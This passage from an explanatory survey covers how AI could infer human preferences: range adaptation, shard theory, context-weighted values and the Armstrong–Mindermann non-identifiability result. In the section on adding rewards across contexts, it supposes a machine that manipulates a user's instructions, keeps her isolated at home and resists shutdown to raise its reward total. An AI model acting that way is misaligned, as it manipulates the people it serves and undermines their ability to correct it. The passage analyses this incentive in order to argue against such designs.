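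Schultz and Léon Tremblay reported in 1999 that orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like a record of preference than a measure of value. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons measure value on a scale that adjusts to the range of rewards on offer. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range of juices changed how steeply monkeys' neural responses rose with value but not which juices the monkeys preferred, so a later stage of the decision apparently corrects for the adjustment.

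People who learn values by trial and error don't always make that correction. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which 75 people learned which symbol in each pair was better. In some pairs, each choice won a point or nothing, and in others, each choice lost a point or nothing. Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs, and overall they picked the better one 65 per cent of the time. But when they chose between the better symbol from a losing pair and the worse symbol from a winning pair, they were correct only 40 per cent of the time, significantly below chance.

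The formula shows how this can happen. A symbol that loses a point one time in ten is worth −0.1 on average, but within its own pair, where the best outcome is 0 and the worst is −1, its adapted value is 0.9. A symbol that wins a point one time in ten is worth +0.1, but its adapted value is only 0.1. Someone who remembered only adapted values would strongly prefer the symbol that loses points, while someone who remembered actual averages would prefer the other. The participants were somewhere in between, perhaps because they adapted only partly. Another explanation, which fitted the data about equally well, is that people find getting the best available result rewarding in itself, which would make the context part of what they want.

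Several laboratories have found this effect. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, 561 people from several countries chose the better option about 80 per cent of the time, both when it was worth 5 points more on average and when it was worth only half a point more. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β predicts far more mistakes in the second case. In six experiments in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, people gave similar values to options from narrow and wide ranges, even though the options' real values were very different. But the size of the bias varies. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about 65 per cent of people preferred one of two equally good options on the first test because of the alternatives each had earlier appeared with, but the preference was no longer statistically significant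 over all four tests.

A machine that ignores range adaptation may wrongly infer that someone likes losing points if she repeatedly chooses the symbol worth −0.1 over the one worth +0.1. To interpret her choices correctly, it would need data on which options she saw when she learned what the symbols were worth.

### A neural scale and a stable θ

Even proof of a common currency wouldn't establish that people have a stable θ. Sripada defends a scale that causes choices, and distinguishes it from the economists' utility function, which has to satisfy the axioms. The brain could compare everything in one currency and still value the same option differently when a decoy is present, after seeing an anchor, or when the range of options changes. People in the noise experiments might have used a single scale for every answer, with the first question influencing where they placed the noise on it.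 A machine could account for the effect of a meal by including hunger in the state, but it could hardly include every earlier comparison that might have shifted the scale.

The lack of a neural scale would not rule out the as-if reading either. In Perkins and Rich's study, few neurons combined sweetness with probability, yet a weighted sum of the two described the monkeys' choices well. A machine could learn those weights and use them to pick drinks for the monkeys without modeling how their brains choose.

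Knowing how the monkeys chose would still help the machine recognise mistakes. In some trials a taller bar meant a sweeter drink for one option and a less sweet drink for the other. The monkeys then chose less accurately, even when one drink was both sweeter and more likely to arrive, because they found the bars hard to compare. A model that attributes every error to a small difference in value would underestimate how much better that drink was.

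## Are human values context-triggered heuristics rather than a utility function?

People who choose consistently in one setting may choose differently in another, and monkeys seem able to choose between drinks by comparing one attribute at a time. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in September 2022 to explain why a learning brain might come to choose in these ways. They argue that a person's values are a collection of learned influences on her decisions, called shards, and that no single function produces them all. In their account, each shard becomes active in situations like the ones in which she learned it.

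### How reward could build a value

Pope and Turner start by assuming that most of the brain's circuits begin with more or less random connections, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that it also learns by reinforcement, from a fairly crude reward system present at birth.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. Her reward system responds to sugar, but at first she doesn't know what juice is. One day she happens to grab a pouch and gets some juice in her mouth. The reward strengthens the brain activity that came just before, such as seeing the pouch and reaching out, so she is more likely to grab the next pouch she sees. Later she learns to turn round when the pouch is behind her. Once she can remember where things are and plan ahead, the same influence makes her favour plans she expects to end in juice, such as crawling to the kitchen.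 Pope and Turner describe this as the juice shard "bidding" for those plans. Other shards may favour staying with her father, and she adopts the plan with the most support overall.

CHAI's short summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts become a friendship shard.

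In both examples, the reward shapes the value without being what the person values. The baby doesn't need a concept of a reward signal to want juice. This would explain why many adults dislike the idea of a device that stimulates their reward system directly. It also means a machine that could read the brain's reward signal would learn what had trained a person's values, which may differ from what that person now wants.

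In shard theory, how strongly a value influences a choice depends on context. Pope and Turner apply this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone would ruin her clothes to save a child drowning in front of her but wouldn't donate the price of the clothes to save a distant child. They suggest that her shards for helping respond more weakly to a charity's appeal because, unlike the sight of the drowning child, it doesn't resemble earlier situations in which helping was rewarded.

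### Weighing thrift against generosity

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model called evaluate–commensurate–decide. Preferences in this model also depend on context, but it starts from the concepts people use when they give reasons. First, a person evaluates her options separately by each value that matters, such as thrift or generosity. She then commensurates the values, weighing them against each other to rank the options in a way that suits the context, though she may leave some pairs unranked. Finally, she decides what to do based on that ranking.

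The first step can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action is helpful, she has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action would further it. The second step needn't use weights. She might put honesty first and consider other values only to break ties, or look for the cheapest option that is kind enough. People don't repeat all three steps every time, because they can store the results and act out of habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we can still make sense of a habit in light of the person's values, whereas a shard needn't correspond to anything she would give as a reason.

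Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give £5 or £50 to a food bank. The first two columns show how she scores each gift on thrift and generosity, and these scores are the same wherever she is. When she is alone, thrift has a weight of 0.7 and generosity 0.3. Among friends, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Option | Thrift | Generosity | Total when alone | Total among friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
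| A: give £5 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| B: give £50 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

She picks A when she is alone and B among friends. A function that depends only on the gift can't fit both choices. With weights that add up to 1, she switches when the weight on thrift falls below 0.4. This is one way a person's concerns can stay stable while the tradeoff between them changes, as the experiments on constructed preferences suggest happens in many people.

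A machine that ignored context would misread her preferences. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks A about 82 per cent of the time when alone and 27 per cent of the time among friends. If the machine saw equal numbers of choices from each setting, it would find that she picks A 54 per cent of the time and infer that A is worth only 0.17 more to her than B. It would treat her as almost indifferent, though she has a clear preference in each setting, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

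### Adding up rewards across contexts

A function of both the gift and the company fits her choices easily. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to giving such a function to a machine that works across many contexts and adds up the rewards over time. Its objective would be

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

where s is the state and c is the context at each step. The machine can raise this total by steering the person into contexts that yield more reward. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

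In the food bank example, the best choice is worth 3.1 points when she is alone and 2.6 when she is with friends. A machine that managed her diary to maximize her total points would therefore have a reason to keep her at home alone. It might also have a reason to resist being turned off, since shutdown moves it from a context that yields some reward to one that yields none.

Her choices are no evidence that she is better off alone, because they only show how she ranks the options within each setting, not how good the setting is for her. If we add 1 to every total among friends, she still makes the same choice in each setting, but an evening with friends is now worth 3.6, and the machine could raise her total by keeping her out of the house.

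The machine could ask her which kind of evening she prefers, but her answer may depend on where she is at the time. Suppose she judges an evening only by the gift she makes. When she is alone, her weights give a score of 3.1 to donating £5 at home and 1.6 to donating £50 among friends, so she would rather stay in. When she is with friends, her weights give the same two evenings scores of 1.6 and 2.6, so she would rather go out. Real evenings involve much more than a donation, but the same problem arises with anything whose importance to her depends on who she is with.

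Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a machine that doesn't rank contexts against each other. If she will be alone on Monday and out on Friday, it can compare ways of helping her that week, but it doesn't rank that week against one in which she goes out twice. It would therefore have no consistent tendency to keep her in or send her out. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. Another drawback is that, because it doesn't rank her weeks, the machine wouldn't encourage her to see her friends if she were lonely, unless she had already asked it to.

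The objection matters much less for limited systems. A program that only fills in donation forms can't change anyone's social life, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-sensitive rewards may work well there, for instance if the user selects a mode. They also allow that uncertainty about the objective, which is central to assistance games, may remove the bad incentives. That seems to require the machine to consider hypotheses under which isolating her is bad. If every θ it considers adds up rewards in the way that favours staying in, uncertainty about which is correct won't remove the incentive to isolate her.

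### Would the parts merge?

A person who noticed that she gave ten times as much when other people were present might try to settle on one policy. Some researchers argue that this pressure to be consistent would eventually turn a collection of values into a single utility function.

The argument grew out of work by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who wondered what utility function financial markets maximise. As he recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he concluded that they needn't maximise one. Traders who each maximise their own utility can form a market that nobody can exploit, even though the market as a whole has incomplete preferences and its final state depends on its starting state. He then argued that we can view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function.

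In Wentworth's model, the committee accepts a change only if no member is worse off. If one member cared only about thrift and another only about generosity, the committee would keep whichever gift it started with, £5 or £50, because switching would leave one of them worse off. This explains why a person might stick to a default, but not why her choice would change depending on who she is with.

Shards are also much simpler than Wentworth's subagents. Pope and Turner say that shards don't have their own models of the world, and that most of them pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. But a committee of subagents may be a useful description of someone's choices even if nothing in her brain resembles its members.

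Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, countered that the members of such a committee would make deals until its preferences were complete. Suppose two changes are equally likely to come up tomorrow. One would lower thrift by one point and raise generosity by three, and the other would lower generosity by one point and raise thrift by three. If each member blocks whatever hurts it, neither change will happen. If they agree in advance to accept either change, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. A committee that made every deal of this kind would act as if it had a fixed exchange rate between thrift and generosity, and so a utility function. A person does something similar when she sets a yearly budget for charity and sticks to it wherever she is.

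Even if the parts do merge, the result may not have existed beforehand. In this example, both changes are improvements at any exchange rate between one third and three, so the deal doesn't determine a single rate. Further deals might narrow the range, but the final rate could depend on how the parts bargained and which changes came up first. A machine that observed her before the bargaining had finished would have no single θ to infer. This leaves open whether an idealised version of her would always reach the same result.

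The parts also probably don't have to merge. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the paper's argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose a woman has a job offer in Leeds and can exchange it for one in Lisbon. She can't rank the two, but she knows she could later exchange the Lisbon offer for the Leeds job with a £500 bonus. A committee with short-sighted vetoes would refuse Lisbon and miss the bonus. Someone who looked ahead could accept Lisbon and then exchange it for the better Leeds offer, without ever ranking Leeds against Lisbon.

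She can avoid being exploited in a similar way, by never accepting an offer that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up Leeds with the bonus for Lisbon, she will then refuse to swap Lisbon for Leeds without the bonus, which would leave her worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also credit this point to Thornley, use it to argue that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. They add that many utility functions are so hard to maximise that even an intelligent agent may do better by not trying to.

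Reflection probably makes some people's values more unified, but these arguments don't show that it must unify them completely. Pope and Turner's own account allows for partial unification. Turner has described moral reflection as a kind of deliberation among shards, and there is no reason to expect that deliberation to resolve every conflict.

### The heritability of values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory's assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out random. He argued that the theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Twin studies suggest genes have a large influence on people's values. These studies compare identical and fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis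 of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. For political values, the figure is about 0.4.

Miller also points out that heritability often rises with age, from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood for intelligence. He thinks shard theory implies it should fall, with genes setting up the reward system before birth and experience taking over afterwards.

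Pope replied that the theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability and that his own rough guess was about half. Genes can influence the reward system, which keeps training a person's values throughout life. He compared this to a program trained by reinforcement learning, which acts randomly at first and reflects its reward function more and more as training continues. On this view, a rise in heritability with age is unsurprising. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain strongly influenced shard theory, added in a comment on *The heritability of human values* that the inborn reward function itself changes as people develop. Sex drive, for example, increases at puberty.

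Pope and Turner still disagree with Miller about how genes produce a value like the fear of death. Pope and Turner think the genome can't wire a fear directly to the concept of death, because the concept forms through learning and won't be in a predictable place in the brain. Miller answers that the genome only has to guide development so that the fear reliably appears, and doesn't need to locate the concept to do so. It guides the growth of a hand in much the same way, without containing a picture of one.

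Twin studies may also overstate the direct influence of genes. Sasha Gusev, a prominent critic of twin studies, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that these studies count interactions between genes and the shared family environment as heritability. Suppose a genetic tendency to be sociable makes children religious only if their parents go to church. Identical twins share both the tendency and the parents, so a twin study would attribute their similarity to genes.

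Even if Miller's figures are right, they are better evidence of where values come from than of whether they depend on context. A value might apply everywhere or appear only in certain company, whether it is strongly heritable or learned entirely from experience. Simonson and Sela's twin study suggests that susceptibility to context may itself be heritable. Miller's evidence is more relevant to stability, because he cites research in which genes explained the persistence of traits over a lifetime better than early experiences did. That would give a machine something lasting to infer, such as a general tendency to be generous, but that tendency wouldn't show how much the person wants to give on a particular evening.

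### Old ideas and missing predictions

Early readers of shard theory complained that most of its correct claims were already familiar from research on prediction in the brain and on the mind as a collection of parts. One pointed out that Pope and Turner's "bids" closely resemble an existing account of decision-making in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of the lamprey's brain send competing signals for actions such as fleeing, mating and following prey, and another structure, the striatum, selects the strongest signal and allows that action.

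Turner agrees that the theory owes much to earlier work, especially Byrnes's. He sees its contribution as a different emphasis, for example on how shards interact and how biases arise. The theory's similarity to existing neuroscience makes its general picture more credible. But a lamprey's choice between fleeing and feeding is very different from a person's choice between a career and a friendship. The theory's new vocabulary also makes it harder to find research that would help connect the two.

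A more damaging complaint is that the theory makes few precise predictions. In his overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell describes it as a research programme about how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it acquires, and says it makes several predictions about both AI models and people. But Pope and Turner didn't provide a way to count a person's shards or measure the strength of a bid. Without one, we can explain any surprising choice afterwards by supposing that another shard was active. A utility function over whole histories has the same problem, because it can fit whatever someone does.

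Some of the clearest evidence comes from a neural network that Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied in 2023. It had been trained by reinforcement learning in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the network by altering those parts. So training with one simple reward can produce several goals that depend on context. We would need separate evidence to know whether the same thing happens in people.

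### Telling the two models apart

A woman who gives more among friends might have an ordinary utility function that includes her reputation. Her friends' presence would then change what she gains from each gift, so her options would differ between the two settings. A researcher could test this by having her decide in company while making sure that nobody could find out what she gave. If she still gave more, concern for her reputation would be a less likely explanation, though she might doubt the promise of secrecy.

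A second test would look at how a value forms. Researchers could reward some people for being generous around others and reward the rest for being generous when alone, while giving everyone the same information about what the gifts achieve. If shard theory is right, people should become more generous mainly in the setting where they were rewarded. If they become equally generous in both settings, a value that doesn't depend on context would explain the result better.

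A third test is to make an outcome worse and see whether people stop choosing it. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. A habit triggered by being in a cinema explains this more easily than a utility function that depends on taste.

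Habits like this are difficult to create in the laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra practice failed to make people's responses habitual. The popcorn result also supports only the simplest kind of shard. A shard that helps someone plan, as the juice shard eventually does, should respond when the person learns that the juice has gone off.

A person can also have a utility function and still follow context-triggered rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that many habits and biases sensibly save mental effort, so someone with a single set of priorities might still use different shortcuts in different places. If so, her choices should become more alike across contexts when she has more time to think and more at stake. If she thinks carefully about both gifts and still believes £5 was right at home and £50 among friends, the context is probably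 part of what she cares about.

This doesn't necessarily rule out an assistance game. θ could be a rule that gives the weight of each value in each context, as long as the rule is compact enough to work in settings the machine hasn't seen. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a setting affect how much thrift matters to her, such as whether friends are present and whether she is tired. If each feature raises or lowers the weight by a fixed amount, the machine has to learn eleven numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting weight. But if every combination of features has its own weight, the machine has to learn 1,024 numbers, and it will have no evidence about most of the situations in which she needs help.

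## Can a reward function be recovered from imperfect behaviour?

Suppose a person does have a reward function but pursues it badly because she forgets things, misjudges the odds and gives in to temptation. A machine that watches her has to work out both what she wants and how her wants turn into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a machine can't work out both from her behaviour alone, even with a complete record of it.

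### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. Her planner, p, is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and limitations. The result is her policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The machine can observe only π. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows all of π. It can then predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing.

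The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. If π is a person's policy, this pair fits her behaviour perfectly. Since this works for every reward function, her behaviour rules none of them out.

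For example, a woman on a diet might eat cake whenever a colleague brings some to the office. Most people would say she wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation, which I'll call the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit equally well. A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, an anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest, and an indifferent planner does the same thing whatever the rewards are.

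| Planner | Reward function | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Losing weight matters more than cake | Keep cake out of her way |
| Greedy | 1 for eating the cake, 0 for refusing | Bring more cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for eating the cake, 0 for refusing | Keep cake out of her way |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Nothing would help or harm her |

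The anti-greedy pair happens to lead to good advice about cake. But it also assigns a reward of −1 to whatever she does in every other situation, so a machine that relied on it would try to stop her seeing her friends too.

Less artificial pairs can cause the same problem. In a comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, a reader imagines a machine that concludes people want heroin. People who try heroin then act as if they want it, so the machine treats everyone else's abstinence as a mistake.

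### How badly the machine could do

A machine that doesn't know R might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever R turns out to be. The standard measure is regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the machine's policy earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy m the machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ · max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

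Under some reward function, the machine's policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible combination of policy and reward function.

Suppose the machine orders lunch for the dieter, the only options are cake and salad, and rewards range from −1 to 1. Its regret is highest, at 2, when it orders an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always orders cake risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, it gets 0 on average when it could have got 1, whichever option she wants, so its expected regret is never more than 1. No policy can guarantee less, but choosing by coin toss hardly helps the dieter.

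Everitt and colleagues studied machines that see a corrupted version of the true reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best behaviour. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper was therefore not new. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the important contribution but needed more rigorous support.

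### Why simplicity does not settle it

Strange hypotheses fit the data in every science, and scientists usually discard them in favour of simpler ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Choosing wrongly between this theory and general relativity does no practical harm, because both make the same predictions. But two planner–reward pairs that predict the same human behaviour can lead a machine to do opposite things.

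Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces π. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for π with a line or two added, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few lines also turn a program for π into any of the three degenerate pairs. The greedy pair needs only a rule that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to the rest, and a loop that finds the highest number. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
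3. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged. The sensible pair is therefore about as simple as one with exactly the opposite reward function.
4. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is.

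The anchoring experiments illustrate the fourth step. Arbitrary numbers moved the students' offers for some products more than for others, and a sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and student. The greedy pair has no such effects to specify, because under it nobody ever makes a mistake. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't make the sensible pair simpler than the greedy one.

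The first three steps depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. How much code to allow is a matter of judgement, and the more they allow, the less it means to be among the simplest pairs. Allowing 20 extra binary digits lets in about a million times as many programs.

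They offer the fourth step only as a conjecture. By a reasonable pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. Nobody has a formal definition of this, and having one would come close to solving the problem. Their evidence is that these judgements vary even when the behaviour is the same. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. People asked by Slovic and Tversky which answers to Allais's questions were rational disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Philosophers and economists have also long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

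This evidence shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than π. If her wants, acting through her biases, produce π, the shortest program for π may contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would select the sensible pair by a narrow margin. If habits and context-triggered shards produce her behaviour instead, the shortest program may contain nothing that we could call a planner or a reward function. So whether a preference for simplicity can recover θ depends partly on whether θ exists in the realist sense.

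This objection doesn't affect the third step. Suppose reversing the signs takes three binary digits and each extra digit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. The opposite of her true reward function then starts out an eighth as likely as the true one, and since both predict the same behaviour, observing her will never lower that ratio. We could exclude the opposite by assuming that people don't systematically pursue the reverse of what they want. But that is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about what people want or how well they pursue it that can't be learned from observing their behaviour.

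### What a fixed planner makes possible

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids all this by fixing the planner in advance. If the machine assumes that the dieter is Boltzmann-rational and that it knows her β and discount factor, her behaviour does narrow down the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out how far. Two reward functions r and r′ lead to the same behaviour exactly when, for some function Φ of the situation,

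r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation and E takes the average over what might happen. The added terms work like a cloakroom deposit, which she pays on entering a place and gets back on leaving. Over a whole visit the deposit cancels out, so it gives her no reason to act differently.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for more general environments and adds that behaviour can't reveal the rewards of steps that never occur. These ambiguities are much milder than the one in the theorem, because a machine that got the deposits wrong would still choose correctly for her in the environment where it had watched her.

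However, what can be recovered depends on how the person plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if people discount the future hyperbolically, as many psychologists think most of us do, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify even the best policy.

### Assuming particular biases

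Hyperbolic discounting is a natural model of the dieter. It divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and eating the cake gives her 2 units of pleasure immediately and causes 3.5 units of regret and lost progress the next day. When the cake is in front of her, it is worth 2 − 3.5/2 = 0.25, so she eats it. The day before, it was worth 2/2 − 3.5/3, or about −0.17, so she planned to refuse. Without discounting, it is worth 2 − 3.5 = −1.5.

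*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences together with biases of this kind. It allows for people who don't discount, naive discounters (who don't foresee their own changes of mind) and sophisticated discounters (who do), as well as different levels of noise and different false beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A naive discounter would behave like Alice and a sophisticated one like Beth.

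In another example, someone chose doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said the person preferred the café, though the margin of error included an even split.

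People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested Alice preferred the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of her detour. People who hadn't seen those trips more often thought that she preferred the second of two doughnut shops or didn't know that the nearer one was open.

A bias that the machine knows about can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about θ. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

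The program makes the normative assumption that a person's preferences are the undiscounted ones and that discounting is a defect in her planner. A different program could treat impatience as part of what she wants and infer that the dieter wants the cake when she is eating it. Agreement with human observers can't show which program is right, because the observers may share the first program's assumption.

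### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so it would help if a machine could learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisier version, making 12 in all.

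Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning reward functions into behaviour, then worked backwards from behaviour to find the reward function. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't get around the theorem, because a person who always maximises R still behaves exactly like one who always minimises −R, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the machine already knew the rewards in some of the tasks. In the other, the network started out as a copy of a perfect planner, so that the planner it ended up with would be not too far from optimal.

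For each method, the table gives the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, and how often the inferred planner and rewards predicted a person's moves in new grids. Both are averages over the 12 kinds of simulated person.

| Assumption about the planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.4% |
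| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 69.1% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a normative assumption, the machine predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted.

With either assumption, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a standard model. But the neural network planned inaccurately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the best learning method earned 88.5 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need to combine learning with knowledge of particular biases.

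Both assumptions are also harder to defend for real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. If a researcher pays someone to collect points, the rewards in that task are known, but the person's planner for collecting points may be nothing like her planner for choosing a career. And to assume that she is close to optimal, we need some idea of what would be optimal for her.

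### Setting a limit on people's errors

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling the planner. Their method uses the behaviour of several people who imperfectly pursue the same goal, along with a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal. It keeps every reward function under which each person's shortfall is within her limit. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If together they show a wide enough range of behaviour, the set narrows to reward functions that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody came close to it. They also construct cases in which a method based on Boltzmann rationality keeps a fixed error that theirs avoids.

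The rewards that can be inferred from the same behaviour now depend on the limit, as they did before on the planner. Suppose the rewards for cake and salad add up to 1 and neither is negative. The dieter always eats cake, so if salad is better for her, her shortfall is the difference between the two. With ε = 0.1, salad can be worth at most 0.55 and cake must be worth at least 0.45. With ε = 1, salad could be worth 1 and cake nothing.

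Someone must therefore know how far people fall short of their goal before the machine can infer what that goal is. A reward function that values everything equally is also consistent with any behaviour, because nobody can fall short of it, so Kim and colleagues need further steps to exclude it. Using the method to infer one woman's θ would mean treating her behaviour on different occasions as separate attempts at one goal, which assumes that her goal is stable.

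Uncertainty can make it easier to infer preferences from simpler choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off yes-or-no decisions and finds conditions under which a machine can identify exactly how someone weighs two kinds of mistake, even if she doesn't decide optimally. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 per cent seems to think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every case were clear-cut, a machine couldn't infer this from her decisions. But a doctor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and misreads a 20 per cent chance as 50 per cent, would make the same decisions. So results of this kind also depend on assumptions about which errors she can make.

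### Thinking as a cost

Resource rationality offers a more principled restriction on planners. It holds that people make good use of limited time and brainpower (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015). A shortcut that looks like a bias may be the best policy once we count the time and effort of thinking. The planner is then the one that gets the most reward after a deduction for that time and effort, so a machine could work out which biases to expect.

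The assumption that people make good use of their brainpower excludes the anti-greedy planner, because seeking out what you like least is not a good use of it. The greedy pair remains possible, because a person who wants exactly what she does, and gets it without having to think, is using her brainpower perfectly. The indifferent pair also remains possible, since someone with nothing to gain has no reason to think harder.

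To infer a person's reward function from imperfect behaviour, a machine needs an estimate of how much she dislikes the effort of thinking. If she stays with an electricity supplier when another would save her £50 a year, she may dislike comparing tariffs or care little about £50. Without normative assumptions, her behaviour fits both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise another difficulty. Many biases are harmful in modern life, so defenders of the idea may have to argue that they were efficient in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this argument because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as what evolution selects for. A woman who uses contraception, for example, plainly has other goals.

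### What people say about their own mistakes

The dieter's policy includes how she answers questions, so asking her whether she wanted the cake gives us more behaviour to explain. If she says she wishes she had refused, the greedy pair can still fit her behaviour if its reward function includes a reward for saying so. Her answer is evidence about θ only if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This assumption is much more plausible than most, though experiments on choice blindness show that people sometimes sincerely defend choices they never made.

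People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. A machine could also try to learn those assumptions from these judgements.

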